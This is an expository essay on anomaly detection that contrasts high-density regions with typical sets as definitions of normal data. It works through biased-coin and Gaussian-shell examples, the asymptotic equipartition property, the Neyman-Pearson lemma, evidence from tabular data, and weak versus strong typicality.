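# High-Density Regions and Typical Sets as Definitions of Normal Data

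## Density, volume and probability in many dimensions

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that looks for unusual inputs, such as a scratched part on a production line, a fraudulent card payment, or a scan of a diseased organ. Most of its methods build a description of normal data, meaning inputs that resemble the training examples, and flag whatever doesn't fit. Probability theory offers two competing definitions of normal data, the high-density region and the typical set. When data has many dimensions, as images do, an input can be normal under one definition and anomalous under the other. This can happen because of how density, volume and probability relate to one another when a point has hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

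### Learning from good examples alone

The roundabout approach is used because labelled anomalies often do not exist, and the few that do seldom cover all the ways in which something can go wrong, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. For example, MVTec AD, a widely used benchmark for industrial inspection, consists of photographs of objects and textures such as bottles, metal nuts, carpet and leather. *MambaADv2* (2026) reports that it has 3,629 training images, all of defect-free items, and 1,725 test images. The scratches, breaks and contamination that a detector has to find appear only in the test set, according to *SwinAD* (2026).

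Researchers call this one-class classification. *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification* (2026) formulates it with a function f that scores each input's similarity to the training class, and a rule that accepts a new input if its score exceeds a threshold b. The choice of b depends mostly on how many false alarms the user will tolerate. Choosing f is harder because the training data contains only good bottles. If it also contained bad ones, a learning algorithm could learn that cracks matter and the angle of the lamp does not. Without them, the choice of f depends on how the designer defines normality.

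Ruff and colleagues add that normal examples can vary widely (healthy people may differ from one another as much as they differ from patients) and that training data are rarely free of unnoticed anomalies. Both problems make anomaly detection harder, but solving them would not settle how to define normal data. Someone who knew the exact distribution of good bottles would still have to decide which new inputs count as like them.

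### Density, volume and mass

Suppose the training examples are samples from some probability distribution. For continuous data, the distribution has a density at each point, which is probability per unit of volume. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. For example, a quantity spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 has density 10 throughout. Adding up the density over a region's volume gives the region's probability mass, which is the chance that a sample lands there. For a small region, the mass is roughly the density times the volume.

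For discrete data, such as coin tosses or text, the probability of each outcome takes the place of density, and the number of outcomes takes the place of volume. The mode is the point of highest density for continuous data and the most probable single outcome for discrete data.

The probability that a sample falls in a region is the region's average density times its volume, so a very dense region with very little volume gets few samples. Similarly, the most crowded city block in a country may hold fifty times as many people per hectare as any suburb, but a randomly chosen resident almost certainly lives elsewhere because the block is so small.

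In many dimensions, a small change in a body's size can change its volume enormously. If a solid body shrinks by 1% in every direction, its volume is multiplied by 0.99 once for each dimension. A three-dimensional body loses about 3% of its volume this way, and a 100-dimensional body loses 63%. In 3,072 dimensions, only about four parts in a hundred trillion remain. Wegner (2021) uses this argument in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* to show that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional body lies just under its surface.

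### Sixteen tosses of a biased coin

A biased coin shows the effect. Suppose it lands heads with probability 3/4 and we toss it 16 times. The most probable single sequence is 16 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss, but its probability is only (3/4)^16, or about 1.0%. We would expect about 12 heads and 4 tails.

| Heads | Probability of one such sequence | Number of sequences | Probability of all of them together |
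|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 1 in 299 | 16 | 5.3% |
| 14 | 1 in 898 | 120 | 13.4% |
| 13 | 1 in 2,694 | 560 | 20.8% |
| 12 | 1 in 8,082 | 1,820 | 22.5% |
| 11 | 1 in 24,245 | 4,368 | 18.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 72,736 | 8,008 | 11.0% |
| 8 | 1 in 654,621 | 12,870 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 | 0.00000002% |

Any one sequence with 12 heads is about 81 times less probable than the sequence of 16 heads, but there are 1,820 such sequences, and together they account for 22.5% of the probability. Each time a head becomes a tail, the probability of a single sequence drops by a factor of three. The number of sequences grows by a factor of 16 for the first tail, then by 7.5, 4.7, 3.25 and 2.4. The total probability rises as long as the number of sequences grows by more than a factor of three, so it peaks at four tails, or 12 heads.

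Longer sequences make the gap much wider. Bob Carpenter's 2017 case study for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, considers 100 trials with an 80% chance of success. The most probable sequence is 100 successes, which is about a trillion times more probable than any given sequence with 80 successes and 20 failures. Yet it never appeared in a million simulated repetitions, where the highest number of successes was 96.

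It is fair to compare a single sequence with a large set of sequences. A sample is also a single sequence, but the size of the set determines what kind of sequence the sample will be.

### The Gaussian shell

The continuous counterpart of the coin is the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. A sample from a standard d-dimensional Gaussian is a list of d independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The sample's length, r, is its distance from the centre. The density at the sample is (2π)^(−d/2) · e^(−r²/2), so it depends only on r and is highest at the centre.

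The squared length r² of a sample is the sum of the squares of its d numbers. Each square has mean 1, so r² has mean d. The fourth power of a standard Gaussian number has mean 3, which gives each square a variance of 3 − 1 = 2, and because the numbers are independent, these variances add up to 2d. So r² is about d, give or take √(2d), and r is about √d. Near r = √d, a small change in r changes r² by 2√d times as much. The spread of r is therefore √(2d) divided by 2√d, which is 1/√2, or about 0.7, and doesn't depend on d. As d grows, samples lie farther from the centre, but the layer they occupy, called the Gaussian shell, keeps the same thickness.

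The approximation is accurate. Wegner proves that the mean length is within 1/√d of √d and that the variance of the length is at most 2 in any dimension. In simulations with 100 points each, the average length was 10.10 in 100 dimensions and 1,000.03 in a million. The variances ranged from 0.33 to 0.54 between one dimension and a million, with no upward trend.

This gives the position of the shell but does not quite explain it, given that the density is highest at the centre and falls all the way out. The explanation is the one from the coin. All the points at distance r form a sphere, and the surface area of a sphere in d dimensions grows as r^(d−1). The probability of finding a sample at distance r is therefore proportional to a growing surface times a falling density:

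r^(d−1) · e^(−r²/2)

In one dimension the surface term is constant and samples are most common near zero. In 100 dimensions, going from r = 1 to r = 2 cuts the density by a factor of 4.5 but multiplies the surface by 2^99, about 6 × 10^29. From r = 10 to r = 11, the surface grows by a factor of about 12,500, but the density falls by a factor of about 36,000. The product of surface and density peaks where the slope of its logarithm, (d−1) ln r − r²/2, is zero, which gives r = √(d−1). The curvature of that logarithm at the peak is −2 for every d above 1, which matches a bell curve of variance 1/2 and so again gives a spread of 0.7.

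| Dimensions | Mean length | Middle 95% of lengths | Density at the centre, relative to density at distance √d | Chance of a sample within half of √d from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.03 to 2.24 | 1.65 times | 38% |
| 10 | 3.08 | 1.80 to 4.53 | 148 times | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.98 | 8.62 to 11.38 | 5 × 10^21 times | about 1 in 10^15 |
| 3,072 | 55.42 | 54.04 to 56.81 | 10^667 times | about 1 in 10^426 |

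The last row has 3,072 dimensions, the same as a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. If a source sets each of those values independently, with Gaussian noise around mid-grey, every picture it produces looks like television static. The picture with the highest density is a blank grey square, but in practice the source will never produce it.

Wegner shows that two independent samples lie about √(2d) apart, which is about 78 in 3,072 dimensions. The grey square never appears as a sample, yet it lies only about 55 from each sample, so it is closer to every sample than the samples are to one another. In the Stan case study, Carpenter makes the related point that a member of a population who is average in every feature is an outlier, because so few members are close to average in so many features at once.

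Klartag and Lehec (2025), in *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling*, proved that every log-concave distribution, not only the Gaussian, has a thin shell once it is shifted and rescaled so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. The class includes all Gaussians and the uniform distribution on any convex solid. After the rescaling, the variance of a sampled vector's length is below the same constant for all of these distributions, in every dimension.

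The uniform distribution on a cube belongs to this class and has the same density everywhere in the cube. Its samples still lie far from the centre, as Gaussian samples do, purely because there is so little volume near the centre. Samples can therefore concentrate in a shell of lengths even when the density there is no lower than at the centre. For a Gaussian, the density in the shell is also lower than at the mode.

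### Entropy as average surprise

We can measure a Gaussian sample's distance from the centre of the distribution, but sentences have no obvious centre to measure from. Both have a density, or a probability in the discrete case, and its logarithm gives a common scale. The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability. It is zero when the outcome is certain and grows as outcomes become rarer, and the surprises of independent events add. Entropy is the average surprise over samples from the distribution.

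Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), the surprise of a toss of the biased coin is 0.415 for heads and 2 for tails. The average, weighted by their probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, is 0.811 bits per toss, or 12.98 bits for 16 tosses. A sequence with 12 heads and 4 tails has exactly this much surprise. The all-heads sequence has only 6.64 bits, which is too low for a usual sample.

For continuous data, surprise and entropy are defined with density in place of probability, usually with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. The surprise of a Gaussian sample is (d/2) ln(2π) + r²/2. Since r² has mean d, the entropy, which is the average surprise, exceeds the surprise at the centre (the mode) by d/2. The surprise varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(d/2). The surprise at the mode is therefore only 0.7 standard deviations below the average in one dimension, but 39 below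 it in 3,072 dimensions. Because the gap grows in proportion to d and the standard deviation only in proportion to √d, in high enough dimensions the surprise at the mode falls outside any range in which samples occur.

In Carpenter's simulations for Stan, samples have much lower density than the mode. In 256 dimensions, the log-density at the mode is −235, while the middle 99% of 10,000 samples had log-densities between −395 and −336. Their median was −363, which matches the negative of the calculated entropy, 363. A theorem called the asymptotic equipartition property guarantees this kind of concentration for long sequences of independent symbols.

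### Where the densities of images and text come from

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs or sentences as one can for a coin. The density has to come from a deep generative model, a neural network that learns to represent a data distribution and can produce new examples from it. The density such a model assigns to an input, or the probability if the data are discrete, goes by the name of likelihood in this literature. How easily one can get at it depends on the kind of model:

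- An autoregressive model predicts one piece of the input at a time, a pixel or a fragment of a word, from the pieces before it. Most large language models belong to this family. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the exact likelihood.
- A normalising flow turns a random Gaussian vector into an image through a chain of reversible steps. Running the chain backwards recovers the vector. The likelihood is the Gaussian density of that vector, corrected for how much the steps stretch or compress volume, and it too is exact.
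- A variational autoencoder also starts from a random vector, usually Gaussian, but its steps are not reversible. It yields a lower bound on the log-likelihood.
- A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it little by little. Its training provides a bound as well, and a deterministic version of the sampling process allows a numerical estimate of the likelihood itself, at a higher computing cost.

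A flow or variational autoencoder generates data from random vectors, and the space of these vectors is called its latent space. When the vectors are standard Gaussian, most of them lie in the shell, whatever the data look like. This does not show that the images and sentences themselves behave similarly, because the calculations above assumed independent coordinates, and neighbouring pixels depend heavily on one another, as do neighbouring words.

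Knowing the density exactly would still not determine the function f from the one-class problem. The density of television static is known exactly, for example, but that doesn't settle whether a blank grey square is like static. The high-density definition counts an input as normal if its density exceeds a threshold, so the grey square, which has the highest density, is the first input it accepts. The typical-set definition counts an input as normal if its surprise lies within a stated margin of the entropy. In 3,072 dimensions, it rejects the grey square for any margin narrow enough to be useful.

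## The case for high-density regions

Defenders of the density definition accept a blank grey square as normal even though they know it looks nothing like television static. They want to enclose nearly all the normal data in as little space as possible, and excluding the square would not help. A smaller region leaves more space outside it in which to catch anomalies. Ruff and colleagues describe the general aim of anomaly detection this way, as finding the regions where normal data has low density or, equivalently, those where it has high density.

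### The smallest region for a given probability

If p(x) is the density of normal data at x, the high-density region is the set {x : p(x) ≥ t} for some threshold t. Users usually set t by choosing a false-alarm rate α, the share of normal inputs they are willing to see flagged, and lowering t until the region contains 1 − α of the probability. For example, a false-alarm rate of 5% gives a region that holds 95% of normal data.

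No other set with that much probability has a smaller volume. To see why, call the high-density region C, and let A be any other set with at least as much probability. The points that A and C share add the same amount to both volumes, so we only need to compare the rest. Every point that is in C but not in A has density of at least t. Every point that is in A but not in C has density below t. The part of A outside C has to hold at least as much probability as the part of C outside A, and it has to do so at a lower density, so it needs more volume. Writing C∖A for the part of C outside A, and P for probability:

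volume(C∖A) ≤ P(C∖A)/t ≤ P(A∖C)/t ≤ volume(A∖C)

For 16 tosses of the biased coin, the 14,893 sequences with ten or more heads hold 92% of the probability, and no smaller set of sequences holds as much. If we dropped the all-heads sequence because it is unlike a usual sample, we would lose 1% of the probability and would have to add 2,187 of the sequences with nine heads to get it back.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

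Small volume matters for detection because of a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. It applies when we know both the density p of normal data and the density q of anomalies. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) states that, among all tests with a false-alarm rate of at most α, the one that detects the most anomalies flags x whenever q(x)/p(x) exceeds a constant.

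The proof is the same exchange argument, with "anomalies let through" in place of volume. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) proves a version that covers both results. Among sets whose total of a function f reaches a required level, the set where f ≥ t·g, for some threshold t, has the smallest total of another function g. When f is the density of normal data, this set lets the fewest anomalies through if g is the density of anomalies, and has the smallest volume if g is constant.

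If anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere in the range of possible inputs, then q is constant, the ratio q/p is large exactly where p is small, and the best possible test is a threshold on the density. This is the main argument for high-density regions. It can also be explained in terms of volume. A uniformly distributed anomaly is missed when it falls in the accepted region, so the probability of missing it is that region's share of the total volume.

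For example, suppose a normal measurement follows a standard Gaussian and anomalies occur uniformly between −5 and 5. These three rules all flag 5% of normal measurements:

| Rule | Measurements it accepts | Anomalies it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Density threshold | −1.96 to 1.96 | 61% |
| Upper limit only | Below 1.645 | 34% |
| Reject a band around the mode | All except −0.063 to 0.063 | 1% |

The designer does not need to know how common anomalies are. Duarte, Seljak and Terao point out in *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for particle physicists, that the optimal ratio doesn't depend on the prior probabilities of the two classes.

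### From novelty detection to minimum-volume sets

Christopher Bishop applied this idea to neural networks in a 1994 paper, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Industrial users were reluctant to adopt neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop saw inputs unlike the training data as an important source of errors, and studied how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the network's output. His test case was a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) describes his method as a one-sided threshold, which treats an input as suspicious only if its density is too low.

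Bishop's reason for using density differs from the Neyman–Pearson argument. Where the density is low, the network was trained on few examples, so its output is poorly constrained, whatever distribution the anomalies come from. Safety was part of the motivation. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, listed the distribution of the input data as part of what one must understand to judge how far to trust a prediction.

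Two years after the novelty paper, the statistician Rob Hyndman published a general account of how to compute and graph what he called highest density regions. O'Neill (2022) credits him with covering distributions of one variable and of several. One way to find the threshold is to draw many samples, calculate the density at each, and take the 5th percentile of those densities. This gives a 95% region without the need to measure a volume. The region can also have several pieces. If a factory makes only green and brown bottles, an interval covering the middle 95% of colours would include shades in between that the factory never produces, but a highest density region would leave them out.

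Hyndman's regions require a known or estimated density. In his 1997 work on minimum-volume sets, Wolfgang Polonik showed how to estimate the region directly from examples. His method searches a family of candidate sets, such as ellipsoids, for the smallest one that contains the required share of the training data. He proved that, under certain conditions, the result approaches the true minimum-volume set as the number of examples grows.

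Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, added guarantees for a finite number of examples, which is what a user has. They also explained why specifying the probability a region should hold is better than specifying a density threshold. Density depends on the units used. For a position in space, switching from metres to centimetres divides every density by a million, but the smallest set that holds 95% of the data stays the same. Their algorithms, however, were practical only in few dimensions.

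In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006) learned minimum volume sets by training a classifier to separate real examples from artificially generated points, which serve as the anomalies in the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

### Nested regions and the cost of including the mode

High-density regions are nested, so raising the density threshold always gives a region inside the previous one. A detector therefore needs only one score, the density, and its user can change the false-alarm rate without retraining. This score is optimal at every false-alarm rate when anomalies are uniformly distributed. The score also ranks inputs. In *Annotated Minimum Volume Sets for Nonparametric Anomaly Discovery*, Scott and Kolaczyk link each observation to its own minimum-volume set and use this to decide which observations an analyst should examine first.

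The high-density rule is also simple. Given a density model, it needs only a threshold, while a typical set needs both an entropy estimate and a margin.

Defenders can also answer the complaint that a high-density region includes the mode, where no samples fall. In 100 dimensions, the high-density region that holds 95% of a standard Gaussian is a ball of radius 11.15. Only 2.5% of samples lie within 8.62 of the centre, and this inner ball is about six trillionths of the region's volume. Removing it would catch almost no more anomalies if they are uniformly distributed, and would turn 2.5% of normal inputs into false alarms. Nalisnick and colleagues, who argue for typical sets, note that the typical set is not the smallest set of high probability.

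A detector that measured how far an input is from the training examples would also rate the mode, the grey square, as the most normal picture, because the square is closer to every picture of static than those pictures are to one another.

The two definitions nearly agree in low dimensions. With a single Gaussian measurement, 38% of samples lie within half a standard deviation of the mode, and both definitions treat these values as normal. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the typical set consists of the points whose squared distance from the centre, r², is within some margin of d. In one dimension, a margin wide enough to capture 95% of samples reaches r² = 0, so the typical set is the same interval as the high-density region, from −1.96 to 1.96.

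The 95% sets remain identical up to seven dimensions. In seven dimensions, r² averages 7 and 95% of samples have r² below 14.07, so a margin around the average wide enough to reach 14.07 also reaches zero. In eight dimensions, the 95% cutoff is 15.51, which is less than twice the average of 8, so the margin stops short of zero and the typical set has a small hole at its centre.

### Evidence from tabular data

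Normalising flows trained on photographs sometimes give higher likelihood to images from an unrelated source than to their training photographs. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) looked for the same problem in tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements such as the details of a card payment. They used all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard anomaly detection collection. On each, they trained a simple normalising flow on half of the normal examples, then scored the other half and the anomalies by likelihood. They compared the results with those of 13 other detectors.

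The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen normal example gets a more normal score than a randomly chosen anomaly. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score anomalies as more normal than normal data. The likelihood threshold had the highest average, at 0.858, and the runner-up had 0.836. It fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it scored 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detectors did too, which suggests that yeast is hard for detectors in general.

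Kim and colleagues wanted to separate real failures of likelihood from hard datasets like this one. They defined the paradox as occurring when more than a set share of the other detectors beat the likelihood threshold, and each of those detectors beats it by more than a set margin. They tried shares from 8 to 12 out of 13 and AUROC margins from 0.3 to 0.6, and found no case of the paradox among the 47 datasets.

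This definition is demanding, since one detector that barely beats the likelihood threshold is enough to rule out a paradox. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that detail, because no detector beat the likelihood threshold by more than 0.166 AUROC on any tabular dataset. The gap is much larger on photographs, where the likelihood threshold's AUROC can be below 0.1 while other detectors exceed 0.9.

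Kim and colleagues also scored inputs by how far their surprise was from the training data's average, following the typical-set definition. The average AUROC was 0.818, compared with 0.858 for the likelihood threshold. The comparison slightly favours the threshold, because they had chosen the flow's settings to suit it. Even so, the typicality score clearly helped only on the yeast dataset.

They give two reasons why tabular data behaves better than images. The first is that most of the datasets have fewer than 100 features, while a small colour image has 3,072 values. Even a perfect model gives anomalies higher likelihood on average if their entropy is far enough below that of normal data. Kim and colleagues prove that, when features are independent, the possible size of this reversal grows in proportion to the number of features.

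One test of this explanation reduced images to fewer, roughly independent components. The normal data were photographs of everyday objects and the anomalies were photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.08 with 1,024 components and 0.35 with 30. When house numbers were the normal data instead, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.86. Reducing the dimension weakened the effect in both cases, but 0.35 is still worse than guessing, so dimension can't be the whole explanation.

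The other reason is correlation between features. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Kim and colleagues cite other researchers' estimate that the intrinsic dimension is 11, or 0.4% of the number of values in each image. For four tabular datasets, they report ratios between 39% and 81%. They add that the likelihood threshold ranked third or lower on 28 datasets, 82% of which had a ratio below 50%. That figure is hard to interpret without the same share for the other 19 datasets. They also caution that their findings may not extend to tables with many strongly correlated features, such as genetic data.

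### The assumption of uniform anomalies

The main argument for high-density regions assumes that anomalies are uniformly distributed, but real ones rarely are. An image drawn uniformly from all possible images is almost certain to be static, while a cracked bottle still looks mostly like a bottle. A guarantee of catching as much static as possible is therefore of little use for finding cracked bottles. Anomalies may even be concentrated where normal data is densest. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* acknowledges that a single anomaly there will look normal, and relies on large numbers of them to make a batch of new data noticeably more concentrated than normal data would be.

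Some descriptions of the method leave this assumption unstated. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) describes the problem as testing whether a new point comes from the distribution of normal data or from any other distribution. It calls the minimum-volume set the uniformly most powerful test, meaning the best one against every alternative. That set is the best test against uniformly distributed anomalies, but a test that rejects points near the mode would do better against anomalies clustered there.

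Defenders reply that every detector has to assume something about anomalies. As *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) explains in the context of particle physics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies only to a single, fully specified alternative, and no classifier is the most powerful against a whole range of them. A detector that rejects the mode also assumes something about where anomalies will appear. Defenders prefer to assume that anomalies are uniformly distributed because this doesn't single out any kind of anomaly. A more specific assumption can do better or worse. Duarte and colleagues note that detectors trained on labelled anomalies can be more powerful than ones trained without them if those anomalies are realistic, and less powerful if they are not.

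## The case for typical sets

Supporters of the typical-set definition start from samples rather than anomalies. They argue that a normal input should resemble what the distribution produces, which the mode often doesn't. The mathematics goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory. Shannon wanted to know how many bits it takes to encode a long message, and the answer depends on the fact that a source will almost never produce most of the messages it could.

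### The asymptotic equipartition property

Suppose a source emits n independent symbols, and each symbol x has probability p(x). Surprises of independent events add, so the surprise per symbol of a whole sequence is

−(1/n) log₂ p(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/n) · [−log₂ p(x₁) − … − log₂ p(xₙ)]

The right-hand side is an average of n independent random quantities, each with mean H, the entropy of one symbol. By the law of large numbers, the average converges to H as n grows. The surprise per symbol in a long sequence is therefore almost certain to be close to H, a result called the asymptotic equipartition property (AEP).

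Chebyshev's inequality gives a rate of convergence, since it caps the chance that a random quantity differs from its mean by more than ε at its variance divided by ε². For the biased coin that lands heads with probability 3/4, H is 0.811 bits and the surprise of one toss has a variance of 0.471. Over n tosses the average surprise has variance 0.471/n, so the chance that it differs from H by more than 0.1 is at most about 47/n. For 1,000 tosses the bound is just under 5%, while the actual probability is about 4 in a million.

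The typical set with margin ε contains every sequence whose surprise per symbol is within ε of H, so its members have probabilities between 2^(−n(H+ε)) and 2^(−n(H−ε)). By the AEP, the set's total probability approaches one as n grows, for any ε > 0.

"Equipartition" refers to the nearly equal probabilities of a typical set's members, but only the exponents of those probabilities are nearly equal. With 1,000 tosses and a margin of 0.1, a typical sequence has between 687 and 813 heads, and one with 813 is about 10^60 times as probable as one with 687.

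We can now bound the size of the set. Every member has a probability of at least 2^(−n(H+ε)), and their total can't exceed 1, so there are at most 2^(n(H+ε)) of them. Every member also has a probability of at most 2^(−n(H−ε)), so if the set holds a probability of 1 − δ, it needs at least (1 − δ) · 2^(n(H−ε)) members. The number of members is therefore about 2^(nH), up to the margin in the exponent. For the biased coin and a margin of 0.1:

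| Tosses | Heads in a typical sequence | Chance that a sample is typical | Typical sequences as a share of all sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 to 13 | 61% | 10% |
| 100 | 69 to 81 | 87% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 687 to 813 | 99.9996% | about 1 in 3 × 10^32 |

The all-heads sequence has a surprise of 0.415 bits per toss at every length. This is 0.396 below H, so a typical set with a margin narrower than 0.396 excludes it.

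Shannon concluded that for most purposes one can treat long sequences as if there were only 2^(nH) of them, all equally probable. A thousand tosses of the biased coin therefore need about 811 bits of storage instead of 1,000. He also proved that if sequences are added to a set from the most probable down, the number needed to reach a given total probability grows roughly as 2^(nH), whatever the total. But a set built this way is a high-density region, with the all-heads sequence as its first member, so the counting result alone does not favour either definition.

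### Dependent symbols and continuous data

Letters in a text are not independent, and Shannon's theorem already allowed for some dependence. Brockway McMillan and Leo Breiman later extended it to every stationary ergodic source with a finite alphabet. A source is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position, and ergodic if, roughly, any one long sequence reveals all of those statistics. *Typical = random* (Landsman, 2023) gives the strong form of this result, the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem: with probability one, the surprise per symbol along a single infinite sequence converges to the entropy per symbol, which is an average over all possible sequences.

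Shannon's example of a "mixed" source shows why ergodicity matters. Such a source picks one of several component sources at random and then keeps using it. Suppose someone picks either a fair coin or the biased coin, with equal chances, and tosses only that coin from then on. The surprise per toss approaches 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0.811 bits if it is biased. The average is 0.906 bits, but almost no long sequence comes near it, so a typical set with a narrow margin around 0.906 would reject almost every sample. A collection that mixes plain and busy photographs could have the same problem, but this would need to be measured.

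For continuous data, Sergey Bobkov and Mokshay Madiman proved in 2011 that the log-density concentrates around its average for every log-concave distribution, without assuming independence. Matthieu Fradelizi, Madiman and Liyao Wang then proved that the variance of the log-density is at most d, the number of dimensions, which is the best possible bound. The variance is d for independent exponential variables and d/2 for a Gaussian.

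In 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation of the surprise is therefore at most about 55 nats for any log-concave distribution. For a standard Gaussian, the surprise at the mode is 1,536 nats below the entropy. But a log-concave density can't have two separate peaks, so these results don't apply even to the factory that makes both green and brown bottles.

### Why a good example should resemble a sample

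The training examples are samples, so if nearly all samples share some property, a new input that lacks it does not resemble the training examples in that respect. For static with 3,072 values, the squared length r² is close to 3,072 in nearly every sample, but it is 0 for the blank grey square. Because r² measures how far the values are from mid-grey, this difference is easy to see as the samples' strong contrast, which the grey square lacks.

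A camera with its lens cap on, or a sensor stuck at its average reading, can produce almost the same blank output again and again. A density threshold will accept this output every time, because its density is higher than that of any real sample. Defenders of high-density regions reply that the space around the mode is too small to matter. This is true if anomalies are spread evenly over all possible images, but faults like these can repeatedly produce outputs near the mode.

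The typical-set rule can also be read as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the input came from the training distribution. An input whose surprise is far above or below the entropy is evidence against that hypothesis, so a density that is too high can be as suspicious as one that is too low.

### The typicality principle

*The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the general rule that a theory is unwarranted if the observed data is sufficiently atypical of what the theory predicts. The paper contrasts this with the law of likelihood, under which data supports whichever theory gives it the higher probability or density. Likelihood only ranks theories against one another, so a theory can rank first even when the data looks nothing like a sample from it.

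In a simple example, a scientist assumes that a set of measurements is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean. If every measurement is exactly 0, the best estimate of the mean is 0, the same as for a properly scattered set that averages 0. Only the scattered set could plausibly be a sample from a standard Gaussian, yet no data has a higher density under the fitted model than the zeros. With 3,072 measurements, the zeros correspond to a uniform grey square image.

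To put the principle into practice, Jiang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual method of choosing the theory with the highest likelihood. They choose the parameter θ that maximises

log-likelihood(θ) + λ · log p-value(θ)

where the p-value comes from a test of how well the data fits the theory, and λ sets the weight of that test. They tried this on a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948. Measurements come in pairs, each pair has its own unknown mean, and all share one unknown variance. Maximum likelihood places each mean at the midpoint of its pair, which makes the measurements look closer to their means than they really are. As a result, the estimated variance is only half the true one, even with unlimited data. In a simulation with 100 pairs and a true variance of 1, the estimate was about 0.5 without the penalty and moved towards 1 as λ increased.

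An anomaly detector and a scientist testing a theory both have to judge whether data looks like a sample from a distribution. The scientist takes the data as given and decides whether to reject the theory, while the detector takes the model as given and decides whether to reject the input. In the formal version of the principle, the counterpart to the false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting a true theory, which at level α must be no more than α.

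The principle doesn't specify how to measure typicality. For independent measurements, Jiang and colleagues suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of the observed values with the one expected under the theory. This is stricter than checking whether the log-density is close to its average.

### Weak and strong typicality

A fair coin shows why a stricter check may be needed. Every sequence of n tosses has probability 2^(−n), so its surprise is exactly n bits. This equals the entropy, so the typical set contains every sequence, even the one that is all heads. Landsman calls the AEP a tautology in this case. Similarly, a uniform distribution on a cube has equal density everywhere, so the centre counts as typical even though samples lie far from it.

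Information theorists call this version weak typicality, because it depends only on the probability of the sequence. Strong typicality requires the share of each symbol in the sequence to be close to that symbol's probability. A strongly typical sequence of fair tosses has about half heads, so a sequence of all heads is not strongly typical. Shannon's informal argument for the AEP began with these shares. He reasoned that a long message will probably contain each symbol in rough proportion to its probability, and that the message's total surprise follows from that.

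Strong typicality therefore implies weak typicality, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a source emits A with probability 1/2, and B and C with probability 1/4 each. The surprises are 1, 2 and 2 bits, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. A sequence that is half A and half B has a surprise of 1.5 bits per symbol, so it is weakly typical even though C never appears. For the biased coin, the two kinds of typicality agree, apart from the size of the margin, because each number of heads gives a different surprise.

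Pictures can wrongly pass the weak test just as easily. Under the Gaussian static source, a picture with every value in the left half set to 1 and every value in the right half set to −1 has an r² of exactly 3,072 and an exactly average log-density, but it is one bright block next to one dark block. The strong test rejects it because Gaussian values should be spread out and these take only two levels.

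But an image that doesn't look like static can pass the strong test too. Sorting the values in a genuine sample of static from darkest to brightest produces a smooth gradient. The gradient has exactly the same values as the sample, so it passes any test of their frequencies. It also has the same density, since the density depends only on r².

### Typicality as passing every computable test

A test that compares neighbouring values would catch the gradient, and a test of pairs would catch a coin that alternates heads and tails forever, which has the right share of heads. But some sequences pass very long lists of such tests. Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, give the example of writing out the whole numbers in binary (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). Every block of digits appears in this sequence exactly as often as it would in fair coin tosses, although a one-line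 rule generates the whole thing. *Microscopic Reversibility and Macroscopic Irreversibility* (2019) argues more generally that the law of large numbers is not enough to characterise randomness, and that adding further laws one at a time may never be enough either.

No infinite sequence of fair coin tosses passes every test that samples pass with probability one, so we cannot define a typical sequence as one that does. Every sequence fails the test of being different from that particular sequence, which samples pass with probability one. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, see a similar difficulty in physics, where theories often claim that the actual world is typical. They point out that probability theory measures the sizes of sets of worlds, which does not tell us what it means for one world to be typical. The same problem arises for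 a detector that has to judge a single input.

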